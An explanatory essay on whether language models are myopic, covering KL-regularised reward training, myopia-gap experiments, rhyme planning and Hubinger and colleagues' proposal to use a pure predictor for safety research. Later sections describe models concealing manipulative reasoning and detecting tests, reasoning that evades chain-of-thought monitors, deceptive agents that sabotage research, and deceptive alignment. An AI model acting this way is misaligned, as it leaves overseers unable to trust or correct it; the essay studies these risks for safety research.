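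### What happens when training rewards whole answers

Reinforcement learning builds this selection into training. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question and a checker scores each one. Training then makes every token in the higher-scoring answers more likely and every token in the lower-scoring ones less likely. The update to a token near the start therefore depends on how the whole answer scored.

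*Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an idealised form of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with rewards of 0 or 1 adjusts the model, on average, in the same direction as training it to predict the next action in its own successful attempts. The loss still applies to one step at a time, as in the card game, but whether an attempt succeeds now determines which steps the model learns to predict.

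In pretraining, the model also never receives its own earlier tokens as input. A later comment on the 2023 essay noted that this changed when OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning on its written reasoning. If writing "let me check that" tends to lead to a right answer, this training makes the phrase more likely, even if people rarely write it.

A model trained only to maximize reward would do best by putting all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. If it were rewarded for inoffensive text, it could end up repeating one perfectly inoffensive sentence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward measured exactly what people wanted. Many developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

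### The best possible model under a penalty

Let $x$ now stand for a whole answer, with reward $r(x)$. Let $p(x)$ be its probability under the pretrained model and $q(x)$ its probability under the new one. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ over the new model's answers. It is 0 if the models are identical, and grows as the new model writes more of what the old one would rarely have written. With $b$ as the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

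$$J(q) = \sum_x q(x)\, r(x) - b \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Since $r(x)$ equals $b \log e^{r(x)/b}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(q) = -b \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)\, e^{r(x)/b}}$$

The terms $p(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}$ don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, $Z$, gives a proper probability distribution:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{r(x)/b}}{Z}, \qquad J(q) = b \log Z - b\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

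A KL divergence is never negative, and is 0 only if the two distributions are the same. So $J$ is highest when $q = q^*$. The best model's probability for each answer is the pretrained probability multiplied by $e^{r(x)/b}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives this short proof and calls the result classical.

A language model writes one token at a time, so it needs the same rule for single tokens. Let $h$ be the text so far and $v$ a possible next token. Let $Z(h)$ be the average of $e^{r/b}$ over all the ways in which the pretrained model might complete $h$. Adding up $q^*$ over every answer that begins with $h$ gives $p(h)\,Z(h)/Z$. Doing the same for $h$ followed by $v$, and dividing the second total by the first, gives

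$$q^*(v \mid h) = p(v \mid h)\, \frac{Z(hv)}{Z(h)}$$

The pretrained probability of a token is thus multiplied by a factor that depends on where the token tends to lead. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, work this out for rewards of 0 or 1. If $s(h)$ is the pretrained model's chance of success from $h$, then

$$Z(h) = 1 + (e^{1/b} - 1)\, s(h)$$

Suppose an answer can open in two ways, A and B, and the pretrained model uses each half the time. After A, the pretrained model earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and after B with probability 0.2. With $b = 0.5$, $e^{1/b}$ is 7.39, so $Z$ is $1 + 6.39 \times 0.8 = 6.11$ after A and $1 + 6.39 \times 0.2 = 2.28$ after B. The new model opens with A in $6.11/(6.11 + 2.28)$ of its answers, or 73%.

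The new model gives A a higher probability than B because of what A leads to, not because of anything in the text of A itself, so it is no longer consequence-blind. Its continuations are also better, which raises its overall success rate from 50% to 88%.

The size of this effect depends on the penalty strength $b$. With $b = 5$, the model opens with A only 53% of the time. As $b$ approaches 0, the share approaches 80%. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the general pattern using $b \log Z(h)$, the "soft value" of the text so far. The soft value is close to the average reward the pretrained model would earn from there when $b$ is large, and close to the highest reward it could earn from there when $b$ is near 0.

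### Conditioning a predictor, or making an agent

The limit of 80% is the share of the pretrained model's successful answers that open with A. A model trained with a very weak penalty behaves like the pretrained model conditioned on the answer succeeding.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that reward training with a penalty is a form of conditioning. In their account, the pretrained model supplies the prior probabilities, the reward acts as evidence, and $q^*$ is the result of updating on that evidence by Bayes' rule. A larger $b$ weakens the evidence, which is why A's share is 73% at $b = 0.5$. In support, they cite many experiments in which reward training without the penalty ruined the text, while methods that aimed at a target distribution without maximising reward worked about as well as the standard method, which includes the penalty. They infer that the standard method succeeds because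 of the penalty rather than because it maximises reward.

This matters for safety because post-training might then preserve everything that makes a pure predictor attractive. Hubinger and colleagues count both prompts and reward training with a KL penalty as ways to condition a predictor, but they are unsure whether prediction is the best framework for models trained on human feedback.

On the rival reading, reward training turns the predictor into an agent that chooses its words for their effects. Both readings give the same formula for text written without outside input, so the formula can't settle which is right. But it does show that how reassuring the word "conditioning" should be depends on $b$. Suppose the only way to earn the reward is a deceptive plan that the pretrained model would write once in a million answers. Training with $b = 0.5$ and training with $b = 0.05$ both count as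 Bayesian updating of the same predictor. With $b = 0.5$, no answer can become more than 7.4 times as likely, so the plan appears in about seven answers in a million. With $b = 0.05$, the maximum factor is 485 million, and the plan makes up 99.8% of the new model's answers.

The readings give different results when luck plays a part. Zhang warns that the simple formula can fail for agents that use tools with random outputs, because multiplying the probabilities of whole runs may change the probabilities of events that the model doesn't control. This applies to the card game, because a game that starts with a heart depends on chance. A random player conditioned on winning opens with a diamond 33% of the time, while the best strategy under Zhang's equations for random environments, with $b = 0.1$, does so 97% of the time. Conditioning on a win partly means assuming good luck, whereas a player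 trained on reward faces the actual odds. AI agents that browse the web or run code constantly deal with chance events they don't control, so the agent reading is more accurate for them.

Cai and colleagues stress that the formula describes the exact optimum with $b$ above 0, so it doesn't automatically apply to a model partway through training or to one trained without a penalty. DAPO, a popular method for training models to reason, has no explicit penalty. Its success weakens the argument that the penalty is what matters, although other features of training can also keep a model close to where it started. Hubinger and colleagues note that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training early, and that a common reinforcement-learning method already limits the size of each step.

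Zhang's method instead penalises distance from a recent version of the model in training, which changes as training goes on. If each of $n$ rounds reached the whole-answer optimum and the next round started from there, the result would be proportional to $p(x)\,e^{n r(x)/b}$. Ten rounds at $b = 0.5$ would then have the same effect as one round at $b = 0.05$, which is enough for the one-in-a-million plan to dominate.

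The conditioning reading is therefore strongest when a model only writes text and a substantial penalty keeps it close to the pretrained model. The agent reading fits better when tool-using agents are trained for a long time with a weak or moving penalty.

### Does reward training make models look further ahead?

Rewarding whole answers ends consequence-blindness, but it doesn't necessarily make a model plan further ahead. The model can learn that a certain first step works without working out the steps that follow, as a chess player can memorise a good opening without understanding it.

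Yu and colleagues point out that in standard reward training the first action of a long run gets credit for the final success, but nothing requires the model to anticipate its later actions. They added a training task in which the model also had to predict its next several actions at every step of a successful run. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, this made training up to twice as sample-efficient as GRPO alone. It also improved overall results on four other benchmarks, although performance fell on one set of customer-service tasks for an airline. The extra task would probably have helped less if reward alone had already taught the model to foresee its actions.

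Probes of the network's internal values also suggest a short horizon. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on networks to predict a model's final answer from its internal values while it was still reasoning. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model they had trained with GRPO on the test tasks. One task was to say whether a digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a list. The add-on networks did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, and then their accuracy rose above 90%. On easier questions, they could roughly predict the answer early on.

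The counting task is a hard test of planning, since even a person would not know the answer before the end of the list. The person would still plan to keep counting, though. The result is therefore good evidence that these models don't work out the answer in advance, but weaker evidence about whether they plan the procedure.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tested planning more directly. The models, which included GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 series, were noticeably better at using the latest feedback to choose their next action than at planning several actions ahead under constraints that would matter only later. Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, so the size of the gap may have changed.

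Reward training may help a model solve longer problems mainly by making it write more. A model that writes out forty short steps can solve a long problem even if it looks only a step or two ahead at a time. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studied a similar odd-or-even task with training text that included both short and long solutions. Pretraining followed by a reward for the right final answer taught the task better than prediction alone, and the model's answers grew longer during the reward stage. The formula for $q^*$ predicts this growth if long solutions succeed more often, because the reward then increases their share. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) contrasts the short-horizon, reactive responses of early models with the rewarded multi-step reasoning of o1 and its successors.

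The table shows which kind of myopia each type of training favours, though the trained network may not have that kind.

| Training | Cognitive myopia | Value myopia | Consequence-blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human text | No, because guesses about later text help with the next token | No, because later predictions shape earlier computation | Yes, because the text is already fixed |
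| Pretraining on text partly from other models | No | No | Yes within one run, but less clear if the model resembles the author |
| Post-training on worked examples by people | No | No | Yes, as in pretraining |
| Repeated retraining on the model's own successful outputs | No | No | Yes within a round, but not across rounds |
| Reward for whole answers, with a penalty | No, though nothing directly trains foresight | No, because early tokens get credit for the final result | No, with the penalty limiting how far results can outweigh $p(x)$ |
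| Reward for whole answers, without a penalty | No, though nothing directly trains foresight | No, because early tokens get credit for the final result | No, and the objective sets no such limit |

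## Experiments on whether models prepare for later tokens

Pretraining favors computation at early tokens that helps only with predicting later ones. Only experiments can show how much of this computation trained networks do. Some researchers train a network in a way that prevents it from learning to prepare for later tokens, then measure how much worse it predicts than an ordinary network. Others look inside a trained model for traces of words it hasn't written yet.

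These experiments bear on three different claims. A model thinks ahead if it computes something about later text before reaching it. It trades if it makes a slightly worse prediction now in order to make better ones later. It steers if it selects words for the text they will lead to. Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the next. For example, a chess commentator thinks ahead but doesn't influence the game.

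### How later positions use earlier work

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. At every position it keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, which each layer updates. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the hidden state after the last layer. Attention lets a layer use the hidden states at earlier positions. It scores each one for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted information to the current hidden state.

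As in the Eiffel Tower example, an error at a later position also adjusts the work done at earlier ones. The network uses the same parameters $\theta$ everywhere, but it helps to imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy, $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, then

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{j} \sum_{i \le j} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

$\nabla$ stands for the gradient, which specifies how to change each parameter to lower the loss. Terms with $i = j$ adjust the computation at position $i$ to improve the prediction there, while terms with $i < j$ adjust it to improve a later prediction. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms with $i = j$ and 2,016 with $i < j$.

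Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give two explanations for why earlier hidden states are useful later. One is pre-caching, or computing something now that only later steps need. The other is breadcrumbs, where the network computes something because it helps now, and it happens to help later too. To continue "The violinist picked up her", a model needs to represent that she is a violinist. If that representation later helps it predict "concert", it is a breadcrumb. Looking up the Eiffel Tower's city when the next word is almost certainly "is" would be pre-caching.

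Finding the city in the hidden state at "Tower" doesn't show that the network is preparing for a later token, because the location might also help a little with predicting the next word. Wu and colleagues trained networks using only the terms with $i = j$. In this "myopic" training, later positions use a copy of the earlier hidden states that is treated as fixed numbers. The network can still use information from the past, but training never adjusts the earlier computation to reduce a later error. If the myopic network predicts as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary network's performance. Any additional loss in the myopic network is called the myopia gap.

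They also prove that myopic training converges to a network in which the computation at each step is the best possible for that step's own prediction, given the past. The proof assumes a simple bowl-shaped loss, which real networks don't have, so the gaps they measure in those networks are estimates.

### A task that needs preparation

To check that pre-caching can happen at all, Wu and colleagues invented a task that is very hard without it. At each position $n$, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The right answer is

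$$y_n = \begin{cases} x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0 \\ \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n = 1 \end{cases}$$

The sine of the current number isn't needed for the current answer, but it enters a later sum if any of the next ten switches is on. A network that prepares for this computes one sine at each position and stores it, so when a switch comes on it only has to add ten stored values, whereas a network that doesn't prepare has to compute ten sines at once from the raw numbers.

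The table gives the loss divided by $p$. A network that always answered zero would score 1.26.

| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic networks learned very little about the sums. Ordinary training taught the network to compute the sines even at $p = 0.01$, where all of the next ten switches stay off about 90% of the time and the sine goes unused. Wu and colleagues confirmed this with probes, which are small models that estimate a quantity from the hidden state. After the first layer, the probes could recover the sine of the current number but not of earlier ones. After the second layer, they could recover the earlier ones too.

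So ordinary training can produce pre-caching. But the task doesn't show that the network sacrifices accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones. When the switch is off, the network only has to copy $x_n$, which leaves plenty of capacity for computing a sine as well.

### Ordinary text

Predicting English text requires much less preparation for later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained several networks with the same design as the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens.

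| Network | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |
| Reads the ordinary network's hidden states, works only on the next token | 3.26 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the ordinary network typically gives the true token a probability about 13% higher than the myopic network does. The gap is small compared with the total benefit of access to earlier positions, which lowers the ordinary network's loss by 2.05 and the myopic network's by 1.93, or 94% as much. In networks of this size, most of that benefit seems to come from breadcrumbs.

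The last row of the table measures the trade-off between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones. This network can read the ordinary network's prepared hidden states and never has to prepare anything itself, so it can use all its capacity to predict the next token. It does only 0.02 better than the ordinary network, so preparing for later tokens reduces the ordinary network's accuracy on the next token very little. The myopic network's results also suggest a small trade-off. It predicts slightly better than the ordinary network at the start of a text, but falls behind as the text gets longer and the missing preparation begins to matter.

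Both measurements come from passages of 64 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. A model could not have lowered its loss on passages this short by preparing for tokens a thousand positions ahead, so the gap might be larger on long documents.

### Does the gap grow with size?

Wu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size, and they call it non-negligible in the largest models. They conclude that larger models plan for the future in a way that small ones can't.

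The Pythia comparison provides weaker evidence than the GPT-2 one. Training the larger models from scratch would have taken far more text than the 10 million short passages the researchers used, so they started from finished Pythia models and trained copies further, some with ordinary training and some with myopic training. The myopic versions therefore began as networks that had already learned to prepare for later tokens. Part of their extra loss may come from having to unlearn this, and a large model may have more to unlearn.

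Informal experiments at the AI safety company Conjecture don't seem to have had this problem. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, researchers there trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data, and tuned the training settings separately for each design. Myopia barely hurt performance at the smallest size and hurt it more as the models grew. However, the essay gives no numbers and includes a caution against treating the result as strong evidence. Both sets of experiments found that the gap grows with model size, and they have different weaknesses, so the trend is fairly likely to be real.

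Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic transformers might be easier to understand, because everything they compute serves the next token. But if the gap widens with model size, developers who used myopic transformers for safety would give up the most performance in their largest models.

### Planning a rhyme

A myopia gap shows that a network prepares something for later tokens, but not what it prepares. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a specific case of this preparation in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they asked it to complete a rhyming couplet with the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

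The researchers built a simplified stand-in for the network, made of parts called features that each respond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. The earlier words in the line changed to fit that ending. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" led the model to write "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

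This is good evidence of thinking ahead, but it doesn't show that the model is steering, or choosing "like a starving" in order to reach "rabbit", because a pure predictor would do the same. Suppose half of the poets who write this first line have "rabbit" in mind and half have "habit", and "like" comes up at a certain point in 60% of the rabbit lines and 10% of the habit lines. The right forecast for "like" at that point is 35%. A model can only get this right by taking the rhyme into account, and if someone removes "rabbit" from its internal state, its forecast should fall toward 10%. Steering would mean giving "like" more than 35%, for example because rabbit lines are easier to finish, and the researchers didn't test for that.

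The couplet doesn't show a trade either, because knowing the rhyme helps with the very next word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, make this part of their definition of planning. They count an internal representation of a later word as a plan only if it causes the model to write both that word (forward planning) and a suitable lead-up to it (backward planning). A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", but this isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" anyway.

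The early look-up of "Austin" is thus pre-caching without planning, and the reverse is true of the couplet. A network trained myopically could still learn to plan rhymes, because the plan helps it predict the next token at every step. So measurements of the myopia gap and studies of rhyme can't confirm or refute each other.

### An accountant and a dog

Hanna and Ameisen first studied a much shorter plan. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an", and the correct choice depends on the word that follows. They tested Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

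In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote "a" or "an". Switching them off made the model worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them fivefold corrected many of its mistakes. Some smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so their mistakes didn't come from failing to work out the later word.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

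Evidence from open models is mixed, partly because researchers have used different tests. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes as well as Claude's line, but it had improvised the rhyme. The researchers found no feature that represented "habit" early and also influenced the words before it. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, when sounds from the first line and the idea of compulsion in "had to grab" combined to select the word.

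Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in Qwen-3. When the model starts the second line of a couplet, its internal state contains little information about how the line will end. Near the end of the line, it retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line. When they replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. They did find a few plans covering short phrases such as "in the night".

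Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged each model's hidden states over many lines ending in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the hidden state of a single token at the end of a couplet's first line. Without this change, Gemma-2-9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed toward words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

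In most of these models, the push worked only when applied to the last word of the first line. That alone is weak evidence of an early plan, because the push may just make the model misread the word it has to rhyme with. A model that improvised by looking back at that word would also change its rhyme.

Their other tests give stronger evidence. They took the second lines the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the models fill in the missing word. The models supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so they had prepared for it earlier in the line. In a separate experiment with questions, pushing the models from "eye" toward "heart" made all 23 write "a" more often and "an" less often.

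These results are compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's if, in most models, the rhyme affects word choice only in the last few words of the line. A line ending "bathed in a golden" would pass the gap-filling test even if the model had not yet represented a rhyme when it wrote "Soaring". Maar and colleagues also found that the parts of Gemma-2-9B that represent the rhyme usually affect its predictions near the end of the line.

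*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows most clearly that a model may not use a plan that can be read from its hidden states. Ma and Rui trained probes to read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. The probes worked better in larger models in all three families tested. They then replaced that hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did, because those models relied on the last word of the first line instead.

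Ma and Rui also ran their probes on ordinary text. When predicting eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each word is. Models seem to prepare for later tokens when a task such as rhyming requires it, and much less in general.

### Planning in code

Code may require planning more often than prose does. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 simple programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve, and found that it planned in some places and improvised in others, sometimes switching between the two from one token to the next. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each. Python counts from zero, so the correct code refers to the second item as `[1]`. When the model wrote a comma earlier in the line, features for that "1" were already active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the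 comma, and the program failed.

Without instruction tuning, the model also planned, but it did worse on the tasks that involved planning. Instruction tuning seems to have improved a skill that pretraining had already produced. Maar and colleagues also found higher planning scores for instruction-tuned models than for their pretrained versions.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why pretraining alone might produce so little backward planning. If a model doesn't plan for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", so the error doesn't affect later predictions. When a model learns from its own output, the wrong article stays in the text and the model has to continue from it. They therefore expect reinforcement learning to encourage planning more than pretraining does, though their experiments didn't compare the two.

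### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Rhymes and articles involve only small plans. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for larger ones in Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found the internal pattern that, averaged over 1,000 prompts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. They could then list the words a model was disposed to say at any moment. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it output only the count, but "halfway" and "done" appeared in the list as it counted.

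In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in the model's internal activity even when its text contained nothing of the kind. The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared, apparently because the model had detected that it was in a test. Suppressing those patterns sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. This is evidence that the model reasons, including about strategy, without writing the reasoning down. It doesn't establish whether the strategy is the model's own or a character's, since a predictor has to represent a manipulative character's thoughts to write that character's lines.

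In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even in conversations that nobody interrupted. Words like "honest" appeared in its internal state during those conversations, and most of the improvement vanished when the researchers removed them. Training the model on what it might say later had changed what it computed beforehand, as one would expect if errors on later tokens adjust the computation at earlier ones.

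By late 2026, AI systems had become good enough at unwritten reasoning to worry the people who monitor them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor (2026)*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. AISI researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技.

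The improvement seems to come largely from better prediction. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their underlying pretrained model has a lower perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average pretraining loss per token. Some changes to the network's design also helped. Reinforcement learning instead made models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

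These results show that models can do a lot of work before they write an answer, but they don't show a trade, steering or even pre-caching. A network might do all the work in its layers at the last token of the question, or it might start while reading the question and store partial results. Those partial results would count as pre-caching only if they didn't help predict the rest of the question. Wu and colleagues found signs of pre-caching in a small multiplication experiment, where models used meaningless filler tokens, such as rows of dots, as extra room for computation. Their largest language model had 2.8 billion parameters, so their measurements are a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra divides its work.

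### A test for steering

A model that reasons silently about its answer could also choose words for their effects. Around the time of ChatGPT's release, two researchers tried to test for this in InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They wrote more than 1,000 prompts that offered two replies, labelled A and B, and asked the model to pick one at random with equal probability. One reply might be a string of abuse and conspiracy theories, and the other a polite greeting. The researchers looked only at the probabilities the model assigned to the two letters.

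Three of the four InstructGPT models gave noticeably more probability to the letter of the inoffensive reply than the original GPT-3 models did. When both replies were polite or both were offensive, the InstructGPT models gave the letters almost equal probability. The researchers at first took this to mean that the models' predictions for the letter depended on the text that would follow it.

They later decided that the result had a simpler explanation. The prompt contained both replies, so the letter A appeared right next to the abusive one. A model that considered only the next token could have learned to avoid letters that appear next to abuse. They planned a second experiment to compare prompts that required the whole reply with prompts that required only the letter. A stronger bias when the model had to repeat the abuse would suggest that it was avoiding the abuse that would come later.

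One commenter doubted that this would help. If a prompt describes a conversation with an AI that never says anything offensive, a good predictor will avoid the letter A, because the abuse wouldn't follow there. A model trained with rewards on whole conversations would avoid it too. The commenter argued that the behaviour should count as myopic in all such cases or in none. The researchers replied that the cases differ in what the model learned from and whether the prompt asks for politeness. But those differences concern how the behaviour arose, which the probabilities of two letters can't show.

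OpenAI's training methods make the result even harder to interpret. Most of these models had learned from examples written by people and from model outputs that had received the highest rating, rather than from rewards. As in the card game described earlier, keeping only the good outputs can teach a model to favour openings that lead to good endings. The coin-flip experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a similar weakness, since its prompt also described both tasks before the coin landed.

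The two researchers proposed, but didn't run, a cleaner test for pretrained models. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training text, and just once it is followed by a strange string of symbols and then the letter "a" over and over. The string is very unlikely, but everything after it is easy to predict. An accurate predictor should produce the string after "this" about once in 10,000 tries. A model that produced it much more often might be steering toward text it could predict easily. The prompt would contain no polite character that could explain the bias instead.

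## The proposal to get safety research from a pure predictor

Whether a model picks words for their effects matters most to people who plan to act on its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues published the most detailed plan of this kind in 2023. They propose having a language model predict the work of human AI safety researchers, so that people can use the predicted research. An earlier essay, *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, credits the strategy to janus and bases it on the idea behind "Simulators", that a predictor has no goals of its own.

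### Cameras and conditions

The proposal builds on a thought experiment by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues. A model predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that contains a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and sets up a screen that shows it still in place, the predicted footage looks the same as if nothing had happened. Someone who used the model to pick the security plan with the best-looking forecast might therefore pick one that keeps a diamond on camera without protecting the real one.

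Christiano and colleagues hope to solve this by reading the model's internal estimate of where the diamond is. Hubinger and colleagues assume nobody can do that yet and ask what people could safely do with the camera predictions alone.

For a language model, the "camera" is everything that turns events into training text. Someone writes about an event, a website publishes the text, and the developer's software collects it, filters it and splits it into tokens. The proposal's first premise is that a good enough model has some internal picture of the world behind the text and uses it to predict what this process would record. Hubinger and colleagues describe this picture as a network of hidden causes as an aid to thinking, but they don't expect to find such a network inside the model.

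The next premise is that conditioning selects which world the model predicts. The model treats a prompt as information that the camera has recorded a certain text, and predicts what would come next in worlds where that happened. This can involve inferring earlier events. For example, if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday. A user can also supply a note from a researcher starting a project and ask for the researcher's report from a year later. To predict the report, the model has to estimate what the researcher found out in between.

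A prompt can only specify what text appears, though, not whether that text is true. It can include reviews that praise a solution, but it can't make the solution correct. Hubinger and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem with GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is no single solution. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, a well-known research group, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. Reports from ARC may well be better than the average web page, but the new title might simply have made a bolder claim more likely.

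Hubinger and colleagues think that text by people, even very unusual people, is likely to be fairly safe, and that text by AI systems may not be. They therefore propose asking the predictor for the most useful text that people would write, ideally in a world without powerful AI.

Predicting what researchers will have written by 2050 would be especially useful, but a model trained only on text from the past may treat a future date as a sign of fiction. One version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they carried dates after 2022, and classified the same articles as authentic when they carried earlier dates. Its classifications were unreliable, though, since it also classified a report of snow in New York in July as authentic. Developers could attach the true date and web address to every training document, so that a user could later specify a future date in the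 same format. Alternatively, a user could ask for a breakthrough in the present, but the model would then have to account for a breakthrough that nobody expected.

### Where myopia comes in

Suppose the model is partway through a research report, and two continuations are equally likely. Either the experiment worked, and ten pages of intricate findings follow, or the funding ran out, and the report ends with a standard apology. A myopic predictor gives each a probability of 50%. A predictor that aimed for the best average score over the whole report would have a reason to favor the apology, because it is much easier to predict.

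The proposal therefore depends on consequence-blindness, which rules out such moves. It doesn't need value myopia, and it would fail with cognitive myopia, because a model that couldn't think ahead would be no use for predicting a year of research.

A model can't make self-fulfilling predictions during pretraining, but it can in use, because it continues its own text and people act on what it writes. Even a model that optimises only its current prediction might be biased towards self-fulfilling ones. The next section covers this separate problem.

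### Would training produce such a predictor?

A low loss doesn't show what kind of model training has produced, so Hubinger and colleagues compare nine possibilities. They first set aside four that they doubt could reach human-level performance, which leaves five. A loose collection of rules of thumb would have trouble predicting people, because people plan. A model of which tokens tend to follow which would contain too little information about the world, and so would a simulator that represented people but not their surroundings. A model that optimized for something close to prediction, such as good grammar, would eventually perform worse than one that optimized for prediction itself.

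| Internal structure | What it keeps track of | How it chooses an output |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that minimises its loss | What the training set contains, on the assumption that it is in training | Whatever would get the lowest loss |
| Agent that maximises long-run accuracy | Prompts and correct continuations over a long period | Whatever gives the best total, even if some predictions are bad |
| Deceptive agent | Its own goal, such as the number of paperclips in the world | Whatever serves that goal, including good predictions during training |
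| General inductor | Every process that might be producing its data | An average of what those processes would produce next, weighted by how likely each is |
| Predictor with physical cameras | One real process, such as the scraping of certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | What that process would record next |

The proposal needs the last of these, the pure predictor. When deployed, the agent that maximises long-run accuracy might end the research project early, and the deceptive agent might sabotage the research.

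The general inductor considers every process that might be producing its data, including a simulation. A malign future AI could exploit this by running many simulations of the predictor. If the predictor gave these simulations enough weight, it would predict whatever the AI had put in them. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture and see no way to fix it with a better prompt, since anything in the prompt could also appear in a simulation.

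Even a sincere predictor could be unsafe because of the algorithms it runs internally. To predict a difficult text, it might search through possible algorithms, find one that pursues some aim, and run it. An agent with good values would try to avoid this, but a pure predictor has no reason to.

### The argument from simplicity

A common argument is that if training tends to find simple solutions, it will tend to find deceptively aligned models. Any capable model needs a good picture of the world, whatever its goal. Once it has that picture, a goal like making paperclips takes little extra information to specify, while satisfying human preferences takes a lot. A model with a simple goal of its own can work out what its trainers want to see whenever it needs to, so it can score as well as an honest model while storing less information.

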